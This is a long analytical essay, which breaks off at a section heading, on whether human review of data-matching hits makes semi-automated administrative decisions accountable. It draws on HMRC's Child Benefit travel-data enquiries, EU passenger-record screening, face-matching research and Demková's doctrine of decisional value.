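# Does a human in the loop make semi-automated administrative decisions accountable? The decisional value of information and the evidence on human review

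## Semi-automated decisions and what accountability asks of them

A semi-automated administrative decision is one that an official of a public authority formally takes using information produced by a computer system. For example, a benefit agency may act on a flag from another department's database, or an immigration service may refuse a permit after a border system returns a match. Lawyers and engineers call the official the "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the phrase narrowly, as a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision, and observe that regulators often respond to worries about such systems by requiring or encouraging the involvement of such a person. Scholars and regulators disagree about whether this makes the decision accountable.

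The following case and its rules are invented to introduce the terms. Ana Reis receives a monthly housing benefit. On 12 May an officer at the benefit agency finds a new entry in the work queue. According to border records, Reis flew out of the country on 3 March and has not come back. Under the agency's rules, entitlement ends after eight weeks abroad, but the agency may keep paying for up to six months if the claimant has a compelling reason to be away. The officer must decide whether to stop the payment.

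### From the match to the decision

The queue entry came from data matching, the automated comparison of records in two or more databases to find those that concern the same person or conflict. British local authorities know the technique from the National Fraud Initiative, which the Cabinet Office and the UK's public audit bodies run together. Audit Wales' *Code of Data Matching Practice* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing and detecting fraud and error, so that public bodies get better value for public money. At the border, the purpose is usually to find out whether the authorities already know a person. An official handling a residence permit application may search the Schengen Information System, a database that European states share, and find that another country has banned the applicant from entry.

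A hit is an output that singles a person out for attention. It can come from a data match or from screening rules, which are sets of general characteristics, such as age, nationality and occupation, that an authority uses to flag people it does not yet know. A hit does not establish anything by itself. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative privacy notice additional information* states that a match may indicate an inconsistency, but that nobody can assume fraud, error or any other explanation until someone has investigated.

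The hit on Reis could be false in several ways, and on the officer's screen each would look exactly like a true hit. The traveller may have been another Ana Reis with the same date of birth. The airline may have reported her as boarded when she had missed the flight. Or she may have flown out on 3 March and come home ten days later by a road crossing where nobody records arrivals, in which case every item in the database is accurate but the suggestion that she is still abroad is false.

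The officer's next step is an administrative decision. The Council of Europe's handbook of administrative law, *The Administration and You* (2024), uses the term mainly for decisions that public authorities take about particular persons. It treats the steps officials then take to carry out a decision as execution, not as separate decisions. So when the payment system leaves Reis out of the June run, it executes what the officer approved in May, and nobody will decide anything about her again unless she complains.

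Part of the officer's task involves discretion, which the handbook describes as the power to choose the solution the authority considers most appropriate from several that are legally admissible. Whether Reis has been abroad for eight weeks is a question of fact with one right answer. Whether to keep paying someone who has a compelling reason to be away is discretionary, because the rule uses the word "may". Whether a reason is "compelling" is somewhere between the two, because it requires judgement but the officer isn't free to pick an answer.

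How much of this a benefit rule contains largely determines how far an agency can automate it. Enqvist (2023), in *Striking the Balance*, gives two Swedish examples. The general child allowance, a fixed sum for every child up to the age of 16, has been fully automated since 1979. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency automated the handling of sickness benefit cases only up to the point of judging a claimant's capacity to work, which it concluded required a detailed individual assessment. Enqvist also objects to describing the automated part as mere data collection or "checks". A system that gathers and compares data about a claimant is investigating and evaluating evidence, which is as much a part of exercising public power as signing the final decision.

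If the agency's software had cut off Reis's benefit and posted her a letter on its own, the decision would have been solely automated, meaning that it had no human involvement the law recognises as meaningful. An official's click does not always count as meaningful involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. In *The Decisional Value of Information in (Semi-)automated Decision-making*, Demková chose the word "semi-automated" partly to separate the decisions she discusses from those the GDPR restricts, since a human agent remains responsible for whatever follows the hit. She argues that the hit nonetheless acquires "decisional value", meaning that it comes to settle the decision rather than just assist it.

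### Verification and individual assessment

The officer can verify the hit on Reis by checking that it concerns the right person and rests on the right data. Individual assessment is a separate task, in which the officer judges what a correct hit implies for Reis's case under the applicable law.

Suppose the officer compares passport numbers, asks the border agency about any later entry, and confirms that Reis left and is still away. The officer then stops the payment. The officer verified her absence faultlessly, but nobody asked why she went. If she is nursing her dying father, the benefits agency had the power to continue the benefit and never considered using it.

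In the reverse case, the officer accepts the departure record without checking it and turns to the file, which mentions a sick parent abroad. The officer consults the guidance on whether that amounts to a compelling reason, decides the evidence is too thin, and stops the payment. The officer has considered the individual case conscientiously, but the Ana Reis who boarded the plane was a different woman, so the payment was stopped over a trip the recipient did not take.

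To verify, an officer needs access to the source records and some idea of how the match came about. To assess, the officer needs knowledge of the law and of the claimant's life, as well as authority to depart from the usual outcome. A letter to Reis before the decision could serve both purposes if it let her reply in her own words, since she could say "I never left" or "my father is dying". Enqvist is mainly concerned about online forms that collect claimants' circumstances in fixed categories because software can process nothing else. If a form offers only "holiday", "work" and "moved abroad", a claimant cannot report a father's illness, and an officer who sees only the form cannot take it into account. Enqvist argues that authorities should let claimants explain themselves in free text and should consider what they write.

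Verification and assessment both differ from agreement, though they can lead to it. An officer who investigates, finds the hit correct and the exception inapplicable, and stops the benefit has agreed with the output for good reason. Ratification means approving an output without an examination that could have changed it. Correction means changing a wrong output so that the decision becomes right, which excludes overruling a correct hit.

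### Accountability as a relation

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose use of the word in political speech, which Bovens compares to a dustbin full of good intentions. In that loose use, "accountable" often means little more than fair or well run.

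If Reis appeals, the forum is a tribunal. The agency must tell the tribunal what it decided and why. The tribunal can ask what anyone did to confirm that she had left, and it can set the decision aside. Bovens counts setting a decision aside among the consequences an actor may face, along with fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity. He requires only that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is just supplying information. An ombudsman who cannot issue binding orders may still qualify as a forum. Publishing statistics about the matching programme would not be enough, in his view, because transparency does not by itself bring anyone before a particular body that asks questions.

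In law, this relation usually takes the form of two institutions. One is the duty to give reasons, which obliges an authority to state the factual and legal grounds of its decision. SIGMA's *Adequacy of the law(s) on administrative procedures to ensure good administration*, a checklist from a joint programme of the OECD and the EU, lists this duty among the guarantees that a procedure law should contain, along with the right to be heard before the decision and the right to appeal. Reis would find out from the reasons that the agency has mistaken her for someone else.

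In judicial review, a court examines whether an authority acted lawfully. In many legal systems, the court does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. Under the Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2007)7* (2007), private persons should be able to seek such review of any administrative decision that directly affects their rights and interests.

Bovens's actor can be an individual or an organisation, a distinction that is easy to overlook when an official works with a machine. The Council of Europe's handbook argues that because machines cannot be held accountable, decisions made through algorithmic systems should be treated as if public officials had made them. On that view, the agency answers for Reis's lost benefit whether or not an officer ever opened her file. Since the agency can be sued without a human in the loop, the officer has to improve either the decision or the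 account that the agency can give of it.

### Four functions, and how they separate

The officer should add what the tribunal needs to review the decision. The tribunal will ask whether the facts were right, so the officer's involvement should reduce errors. It will ask whether the agency considered Reis's own circumstances where the law required it, so the officer should attend to the individual case. It can test the decision only against grounds that somebody actually had, so the officer should give reasons. It also needs someone who can respond when the account does not satisfy it, so the officer should be able to answer for the decision.

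These four correspond to some of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues say regulators may have in mind when they require a human. The corrective role includes fixing plain mistakes, changing outputs that are nominally right but wrong for the circumstances (which they call situational correction), and countering bias. An officer who sees one file at a time is badly placed to counter bias, since it shows up across many files. The justificatory role is to provide reasoning, and the accountability role is to provide someone who bears liability or censure.

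Crootof and colleagues add a dignitary role, based on the argument that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats her as an object. The strong form of the argument is that a human presence is respectful in itself. The weaker form, which they find more palatable, is that a human shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening to her particular circumstances or giving her a way to contest the result. For Reis, the weaker form means individual attention and reasons. The remaining roles have less to do with whether the decision about her was a good one: taking over when a system breaks down, slowing it down, preserving jobs, linking the system to its users, and serving as proof that the authority has done something.

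An officer may perform some of the four functions without the others. One may catch most false hits but record no reasons, which leaves the people whose hits were true with nothing to contest. Another may approve whatever the system produces and then write fluent reasons, an explanation that Crootof and colleagues call little more than a post hoc rationalisation. They also point out that tailoring every case to individual circumstances can reduce consistency and accuracy, because claimants in the same position no longer get the same treatment and officials may introduce mistakes of their own.

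Answering for a decision is the easiest function to give a human in name only. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold a human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A human who lacks these can still take the blame, and the paper reports two terms for such a person from earlier scholarship. A "liability sponge" bears legal and moral responsibility for a bad outcome, and a "moral crumple zone" does so in a way that protects the technological system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

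Each function therefore needs its own test, and a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other three functions. To learn whether officers reduce errors, one would compare final decisions with the true facts, with and without the officer. The test for individual attention is whether a relevant circumstance, once known, could change the outcome. The test for reasons is whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. The test for answerability is what the person who answers for the decision could have done differently when it was made.

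### What divides legislators and critics

Legislators have a serious case for relying on officials. No rule or program anticipates every claimant's circumstances, and a system that compares travel dates cannot take account of a father's illness that appears in no database. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) traces the idea of human review to the realisation that automated decisions are efficient but can do serious harm when the systems err. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, singles out human oversight during operation in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect. An officer could have kept Reis's benefit running, whereas a court might restore it only after she has lost her flat. Giving up matching altogether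 would mean paying claims that are wrong, so having a responsible official review each hit before it affects the claimant looks like a sensible way to combine the benefits of matching and human judgment.

Critics doubt that the official will behave as this account requires. Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. An officer with this bias might read a letter from Reis saying she is at home and still trust the border record more. The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process becomes in effect automated.

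Policymakers add a human to an algorithmic system because algorithms handle context badly and humans handle it well. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is to assume that the strengths of the two will simply add up, because automation changes the human's job. It may leave the officer with long stretches of monitoring, which people do poorly, and the combined system can end up with the weaknesses of both.

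The most damaging criticism is that an ineffective human reviewer can be worse than none, because an officer's signature makes the decision to stop Reis's benefit look like the considered judgement of a public servant. With that signature, the decision may fall outside the rules for solely automated decisions, and if it proves wrong there is an individual to blame. The EDPS also warns that organisations that rely on operators to catch errors may put less effort into testing the system beforehand. On this argument, requiring human involvement helps keep a faulty matching programme in use, because the authority can always reply that a person decides.

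Legislators can accept that some officials rubber-stamp decisions and still argue that training, time and better access to records would cure this, and that even a poor check stops some wrongful decisions that would otherwise go through. Critics reply that authorities buy these systems to save the time officials would spend checking. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts: how often officers like Reis's actually examine a hit, what they can see when they do, and whether the outcome changes when the hit is wrong.

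## How a data match is made and what checking it removes

How often a hit is wrong depends on choices that other people made before it reached the officer's queue. In Reis's case, somebody decided which fields of the benefit file and the border file to compare, how closely they had to agree, and what travel pattern would count as a sign that a claimant had moved abroad. Each choice introduces its own kind of error, and a check that catches one kind may miss another.

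### From two records to a hit

An analyst starts by choosing identifiers, which are fields that both databases hold and that help tell people apart. A passport number does this very well but is useless if only one database contains it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. To find claimants who had left the country, it sent the Home Office each person's full name, National Insurance number, date of birth and home address, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

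The simplest method is exact comparison, which links two records only if every character agrees. It fails when a clerk misspells a name, a claimant changes her name after marrying, or two systems store the day and month in a different order. These failures mostly produce misses, but a missed link can also produce a false hit. If the airline wrote "Reiss" on Ana Reis's return ticket, the software links only her outward flight to her file, and she appears not to have come home. Exact comparison can also link the records of different people, since two women called Ana Reis with the same date of birth agree on every character.

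Many systems therefore score similarity instead. One common measure counts the edits (letters inserted, deleted or replaced) that turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Turning "Ana Reis" into "Anna Reiss" takes two edits, and the longer name has ten characters including the space, so the score is 0.80. "Ana Reis" and "Ana Rego" are also two edits apart, but each has only eight characters, so the score is 0.75. The analyst sets a threshold, the score at which the system treats two records as one person. With a threshold of 0.80, the system matches Ana Reis to Anna Reiss but not to Ana Rego. With a threshold of 0.75, it matches her to both. "Anna Reiss" may be a misspelling of "Ana Reis" or the correct name of a different person, and the score cannot distinguish the two cases because it measures only how alike the strings are.

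Comparing more fields helps, but some fields provide stronger evidence than others. A standard method gives agreement on a field the weight log₂(m/u), where m is the probability that the field agrees when both records concern one person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they concern different people. If sex agrees in 99% of true pairs and 50% of false ones, its weight is about 1. If date of birth agrees in 95% of true pairs and in one false pair in 20,000, its weight is about 14. The system adds up the weights and compares the total with the threshold. But u is an average, and it is very inaccurate for some groups. Where an authority has entered 1 January for everyone who does not know their birthday, two different people in that group will share a date of birth far more often than once in 20,000 pairs, so a weight of 14 greatly overstates the evidence.

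A lower threshold finds more of the true pairs but also links more records that belong to different people, and a higher one does the reverse. The right threshold depends on what happens after a match. A low one is defensible if a wrong link only takes up ten minutes of an officer's time, but much harder to defend if it stops a family's income.

Once the records are linked, the software applies a rule as a proxy for the legal test. To qualify for Child Benefit, a claimant must be present and ordinarily resident in the UK, with some exceptions. The Home Office identified claimants whose travel data showed an absence of 12 weeks or longer. Those data came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, which carriers submit before departure, so a person who falls ill and cancels can appear to have left. The UK collects no border control data on exits, and the systems the Home Office shares data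 from hold no border control data on entries. A match can therefore identify the right person, with every field correct, and still be a false hit, because a departure without a recorded return is a poor proxy for living abroad.

The hit then goes into the queue. If it arrives without the score, the source records or the rule, a doubtful link looks the same as a perfect one, and the officer can't tell which of these errors to look for.

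### How many hits are right

Even a matching system that rarely makes mistakes can produce a large share of false hits, because eligible claimants vastly outnumber ineligible ones. Let p be the share of claimants who are ineligible, s the share of those whom the matching flags, and f the share of eligible claimants whom it flags by mistake. Then:

share of hits that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

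In a hypothetical benefit scheme with 1,000,000 claimants, 5,000 are ineligible. The matching finds 4,000 of them, so s is 80%. It also wrongly flags 0.3% of the other 995,000, or 2,985 people. The queue therefore holds 6,985 hits, of which about 57% are correct. An official could accurately say either that the system is wrong about only three in a thousand eligible people or that more than four in ten of its hits are false.

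The share of hits that are right is very sensitive to p. If only 1,000 of the million were ineligible and the matching worked just as well, it would find 800 of them and wrongly flag 2,997 other people. Only 21% of hits would then be right. An agency that takes a rule from a high-risk group and applies it to the whole population should expect this kind of drop, even though the software is the same.

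A check that removed a third of the false hits and none of the true ones would cut the false hits from 2,985 to 1,990, and about 67% of the remaining hits would be right. This would spare 995 eligible claimants an enquiry but leave 1,990 still facing one. Raising the share of correct hits to 90% would require the check to remove about 85% of the false hits. Checks can also discard true hits. If this one discarded a tenth of them, the share would be 64% instead of 67%, and 400 ineligible claimants would be missed.

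A check that discards the same proportion of true and false hits shortens the queue but leaves the share of false hits in it unchanged. The number of hits that reviewers discard is therefore a poor measure of the review's quality unless we also know how many of those hits were false. Checking hits also cannot find the 1,000 ineligible claimants whom the matching missed, because nobody opens their files.

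### Child Benefit and the travel records

HMRC had good reason to try data matching. Child Benefit cost £13.3 billion in 2024-25, of which HMRC estimated £270 million was lost to fraud and error. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments to a family that has moved abroad can continue for years. But the Home Office advised from the start that its travel data could not determine residence by itself and was only a starting point for enquiries.

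HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then looked up each remaining person in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs of continuing work in the UK. This took some judgement, because payroll records also show occupational pensions, which people can receive wherever they live, and a company director may draw a salary while living abroad. The check removed another 527 cases, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 2,245 of them ineligible.

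That is 61% of enquiries, or 54% of the 4,183 matches that remained after the 79 removals. The difference between these percentages shows roughly what the payroll check achieved. Nobody investigated further whether the 527 people it cleared were eligible. If they all were, the check removed 27% of the false hits, close to the third in the worked example. It missed another 1,411 eligible claimants, who lost their payments while HMRC decided their cases. HMRC still took the 61% as confirming its policy of immediate suspension, because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time.

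HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the August 2025 rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after suspension. A workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision in May 2025. The project had no single senior owner, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

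The period covered by the data also changed, without anyone deciding to change it, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout. HMRC had been monitoring the number of hits, and it noticed the change only after the rollout had begun because the proportion of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

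By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. Those affected included people who had cancelled a trip and people who had flown out and come back by ferry or train, because the matching used only flight data. Travellers to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff decided manually to suspend payments. There was therefore a human in the loop, but staff suspended payments before the check that might have given them a reason not to.

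HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October, as calls from claimants multiplied, and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. It trained the new staff to carry out a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November this had led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments. It also let claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they were eligible. The outcomes as of April 2026 were as follows, with percentages of the matches that HMRC investigated:

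| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches from the Home Office | 4,262 | 40,537 |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

In its other early checks, HMRC had removed 2,077 of the 40,537 rollout matches. It put off the cases it had not yet started.

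The National Audit Office's press release put the number of genuine claimants who lost payments without warning at "over 8000", but a note to the same release gives 59% of 23,794, which is about 14,000. The smaller figure appears to be the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry. The larger one adds the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared. They had lost their payments too, so 14,156 is the better count of people who lost payments in the rollout despite being entitled to them, as far as HMRC could establish.

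HMRC attributes the fall from 54% to 38% to the telephone process, which let claimants establish their eligibility on less evidence than in the pilot. It adds that the simplified payroll check was less robust and tended to favour the claimant. On that account, some of the people whom HMRC cleared in 2025 would have failed in 2024. The look-back period had also changed. Because the matching rule, the check and the standard of proof all differed, the two stages aren't a controlled comparison. The 16-point fall therefore doesn't measure the effect of moving one check, and nobody can say how much each change contributed.

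The "confirmed ineligible" category is also somewhat doubtful. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and the published outcomes do not list them separately, so the category presumably includes some claimants who were entitled but never answered a long letter. None of this affects the finding about timing. The payroll check spared 527 people a suspension in the pilot, but in the rollout it came after payments to 5,327 people had stopped.

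HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. It checks payroll records before contacting anyone, uses sea and rail data as well as flights, drops cases where the child was born after the absence, and gives claimants a month to answer before it suspends payment. It also leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, many of whom fly from Dublin or return over a land border where no carrier records them. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in a September letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants flagged in the 2025 rollout, or 90%, had turned out to be eligible.

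Marks also reported that almost half of about 650 closed cases in the new round were ineligible, against 39% in the updated figures for 2025, and presented this as a sign of better targeting. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the 2025 figure includes everyone whom the payroll check cleared, whereas the new process removes such people before an enquiry opens. Without those 5,327 cases, 9,010 of the remaining 18,467 in 2025 were ineligible, or 49%. The new figure is also early. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by late July, and in the 2025 round the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because ineligible claims took longer to settle. The clearer improvement is that eligible claimants now have a chance to reply before they lose any money.

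The rollout did find more than 9,000 claims that HMRC considers ineligible, and HMRC puts the savings at £60 million, which counts in favour of matching. But most of the harm came from suspending first and checking afterwards, and the savings depended much less on that order.

### Passenger records and review before action

Human review comes earlier in the European Union's system for screening air passengers. Airlines send passenger name records (PNR), booking data such as itineraries, payment details and baggage, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. Software compares the records with police databases of wanted people and objects, and with screening rules that describe, for instance, the roundabout routes that traffickers tend to book. Under the PNR Directive, a staff member at the unit must review every hit before it goes to the police or another competent authority.

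In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) reported that automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers. For 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. The reviewers therefore discarded about 81% of the hits in 2019 and 84% in 2018.

The Commission presented these numbers as evidence that the system is well targeted, since the authorities never hear of the vast majority of travellers. The same numbers can support the opposite view. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, responded that the Commission's few success stories had to be seen in light of the mass of data the system processes. Both descriptions are accurate, because the hits that checking removes involve a tiny share of passengers but make up a large majority of all hits.

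Reviewers discarded some hits for reasons other than mistaken identity. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as a wanted person, but some countries also tell their units to hold back hits for offences that the directive does not cover. In those cases, the software may well have found the right person. The 0.11% that survived review were cases in which a reviewer saw grounds for somebody to look further, which does not establish that the matches were correct.

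The German federal government (Bundesregierung) gives newer figures in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), its answer to a parliamentary question. The system processed data on 176.9 million passengers in 2025, with frequent flyers counted more than once. Database comparisons generated 242,427 cases and screening rules 4,615. After review, 100,406 cases (41%) went to the authorities. The proportion was almost the same in 2024, when 89,982 of 214,240 cases went to the authorities after review, according to the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

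A German case can bundle several technical hits on the same passenger and flight, so the figures don't establish that German matching is twice as accurate as the European average was in 2019. A document of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, lists 441,608 technical hits for 2022, of which 87,845 (20%) remained after manual review. Much of the apparent improvement since then may come from counting cases instead of hits. The government gives no separate survival rate for screening rules, so the figures can't show whether flagging people by their travel pattern produces more false hits than looking up their names.

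In 2025, 76,204 of the referrals concerned alerts on objects, and the government has not evaluated what came of them. In 12,819 instances, officers met the passenger after review and confirmed that he or she was the person sought. If the referrals and the 100,406 cases are counted in the same unit, about 24,200 referrals concerned people, and officers confirmed a little over half of them. The members of parliament who asked the question suggested one reason for the gap is that many records belong to people who booked a flight but never took it. HMRC had the same difficulty with its travel data.

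In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about whether the PNR Directive is compatible with fundamental rights, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that individual review had shown "at least five out of six individuals identified" in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. This is a slightly higher share than the Commission's rounded percentages give for 2019. The Court did not strike the system down over this error rate. It held that the system could still contribute to fighting terrorism and serious crime, but that its suitability essentially depended on the proper functioning of the human review.

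The Court therefore set requirements for the review. Member states must set clear and precise rules for the staff who carry it out. The units must give these reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and whether the processing was discriminatory. If the reviewers find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the hit on. The unit must also document the review so that others can verify its lawfulness, and have enough staff and equipment to do the work. An authority that receives a hit may not take a decision that seriously affects a person solely because of the automated processing, and it must give preference to the reviewer's result if the software and the reviewer disagree.

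The judgment also limits the software to protect the individual review. The Court read the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria as excluding self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. With such a system, it might be impossible to understand why the program had produced a particular hit. The individual review would then be liable to become redundant, because the reviewer would have nothing specific to verify.

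As a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the Court treated false positives as a possible obstacle to proportionality without clarifying when a system produces too many. A unit that discards 81% of its hits may be reviewing a bad program's output very well, or it may be discarding good hits along with bad ones. The legal test concerns how the unit conducts the review, but the published percentages can't show which of these is happening.

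### What verification can remove

A second look at the same material may add very little. The clearest evidence comes from face matching, which officials do when a hit is based on a photograph. White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a further test, and officers with longer service were no more accurate, although some officers were very good.

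Checking the output of face recognition software is harder still, because the software picks out the people who look most alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues showed participants lists of candidates that an algorithm had selected from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day again performed like students, while extensively trained specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Experience evidently isn't a substitute for selecting and training people for this task.

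Verification removes false hits to the extent that it brings in information that the match did not use and that does not share the match's faults. An officer who compares two photographs has only the information the algorithm had. HMRC's payroll check added new information, because wages from a British employer in June are evidence of where someone was that month, which airline records do not contain. Rereading Reis's departure record would confirm only that somebody of that name had a seat on the flight, whether or not she had come home by road.

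Independent information is also more available for some people than for others. HMRC knew that the payroll system does not cover the self-employed. A nurse who flies to Spain and returns by ferry drops out of the queue as soon as someone looks up her salary, but a self-employed plumber on the same ferry stays in it. An average such as "the check removes a quarter of false hits" can therefore hide a group for whom it removes none. These people need another way to show that the hit is wrong, such as a letter they can answer before the payment stops.

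Some errors are better removed before an officer reviews the case. HMRC had to examine each of the 826 Northern Ireland cases separately, although most of the people were eligible for a reason that anyone familiar with the Irish border could have predicted. Leaving travellers to Ireland out of the selection removes that error for all of them at once. An officer reviewing the files one by one might clear every case correctly but have no power to change the rule that selects them.

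Even a verified match needs individual assessment. For example, a crown servant posted to Nairobi who has been out of the UK for more than 12 weeks may still be entitled to Child Benefit.

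## The doctrine of decisional value

Verification and individual assessment are worth doing only if the official can reach a different result. Demková's doctrine of decisional value holds that automated processing erodes this ability, even where the law formally preserves it. Demková (2021) set out the doctrine in *The decisional value of information in European semi-automated decision-making* and developed it in a doctoral thesis and a book. She writes about the databases that European states share for borders, policing and migration, but much of her reasoning applies to any official who acts on a match.

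### From assistance to decision

Demková starts from the undisputed premise that a public decision should rest on correct, full and adequate knowledge. Traditionally, information assisted an official, who weighed it and then decided. She argues that automated processing changes this role and makes information a "decisional" asset. In her account, the official stays formally responsible but becomes less able in practice to decide otherwise. She concludes that the law should recognise such decisions as a distinct type, semi-automated decisions, and protect the people affected accordingly.

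Demková's main example is a residence permit. When one EU member state bans a foreigner from entry, the others must recognise and enforce the ban. The state that imposed it enters an alert in the Schengen Information System (SIS), and an officer in another state who later looks the person up gets a hit. On her account, the hit works as an instruction on how to decide.

In an invented case, Daniel Okoro, a Nigerian engineer with a job offer in Lisbon, applies for a Portuguese residence permit. Austria once banned him for overstaying a visa. In March a court in Vienna annulled the ban, but nobody deleted the alert from the Schengen Information System (SIS). The officer in Lisbon searches SIS and finds the alert, which matches his name, date of birth and passport number.

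The officer has the power to grant the permit. To use it, she would have to doubt an alert that looks in order, write to Vienna about a judgment she has no reason to suspect, and explain to her manager why the case was taking so long. Refusing takes a few minutes. She refuses without asking Okoro about the alert, and her letter truthfully states that the alert exists. Nobody ordered her to refuse, but she would have granted the permit if the search had found nothing, and nothing she did after the hit could have led her to a different result.

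### Why officers follow the hit

Demková gives most weight to two causes, "output obsession" (her term for automation bias) and opacity, meaning that officials cannot fully understand how the system produced its output. She also cites time pressure and the mutual trust on which European states base their cooperation.

These causes need different remedies. An officer with automation bias could check the hit but doesn't think to, so training might help. If the output is opaque, she doesn't know what to check. Under time pressure, she knows what to check but doesn't have time. And an officer who takes mutual trust seriously may believe she shouldn't check, because questioning the alert would mean questioning Austria.

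For this reason "bias" may be the wrong word for much of what happens. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, note that an officer often has no practical means of searching all the relevant databases by hand, and would rarely have time. What looks like bias from outside may be "a procedurally mediated push" towards one outcome. They compare the result to a *trompe-l'oeil*, a painting that tricks the eye into seeing depth, because an official who makes the final decision but can't check what led up to it may have only the illusion of discretion. Hofmann supervised Demková's thesis, so the paper develops the doctrine but doesn't independently confirm it. It does make the doctrine less dependent on psychology, since the Lisbon officer could be free of bias and still refuse Okoro.

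The same worry takes a different form in English law, where Kazim and Tomlinson's *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes officials who trust a computer too much as effectively abdicating part of their own discretionary judgement. In their view, the question of how courts should respond has yet to arise.

Unlike the other causes, mutual trust has nothing to do with computers. If Austria had sent the ban by post, Portugal would have had the same duty to recognise it. Demková claims that automation adds to the effect of that duty, but it is hard to say how much. According to Ferfecký's (2024) review of her book in the Czech law journal *Právník*, authorities in some member states trust SIS data completely, while others require various checks before anyone relies on it, even though all of them use the same system. Automation alone therefore does not remove the official's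 capacity to decide, and a good deal depends on what each state tells its officials to do with a hit.

### The comparison with expert advice

Officials defer to people as well as to machines. A banking supervisor may follow its specialists' view of a lender's risk model, and a food safety authority may ban an additive because toxicologists advise it to. Neither can properly check the advice. Demková accepts that authorities often rubber-stamp advice of this kind, so she has to explain why rubber-stamping an automated hit is any worse.

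She answers that the law regulates experts. It may require them to have particular qualifications. Their duty of care obliges them to examine the relevant information carefully, and they must also give reasons. Courts can review whether experts met these obligations, though they do so narrowly. When the food safety authority adopts the toxicologists' opinion, it therefore relies on work they had to justify. Demková finds no equivalent for automated output, and argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if similar procedural guarantees apply to that output.

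The comparison with expert opinion fits some parts of a hit better than others. An Austrian authority decided to ban Okoro, and he could challenge that decision in court. Up to that point he had at least as much protection as a person has against an expert's opinion. The gap in protection came later, when somebody had to keep the alert up to date and software had to match it to an applicant in another country. Guarantees modelled on those for experts would have to cover these later steps. In place of qualifications, the authority could publish tested error rates for the matching. The duty of care could require whoever entered the alert to delete it once the ban no longer applied. Each hit could come with a record of the data and the rule that produced it, which would partly serve as a statement of reasons.

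Galetta and Hofmann argue that EU law already contains much of this. Under the case law on the duty of care, an authority must base its decisions on the most complete, accurate, reliable and consistent information possible. They infer that an authority using automation should document which information went into the particular decision, how the system processed it and how the output influenced the result. They think a semi-automated decision needs fuller reasons than a conventional one. Demková is less optimistic about what existing principles can achieve, but agrees with them on what is missing when an officer writes only "there is an alert".

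### Legal acts and factual conduct

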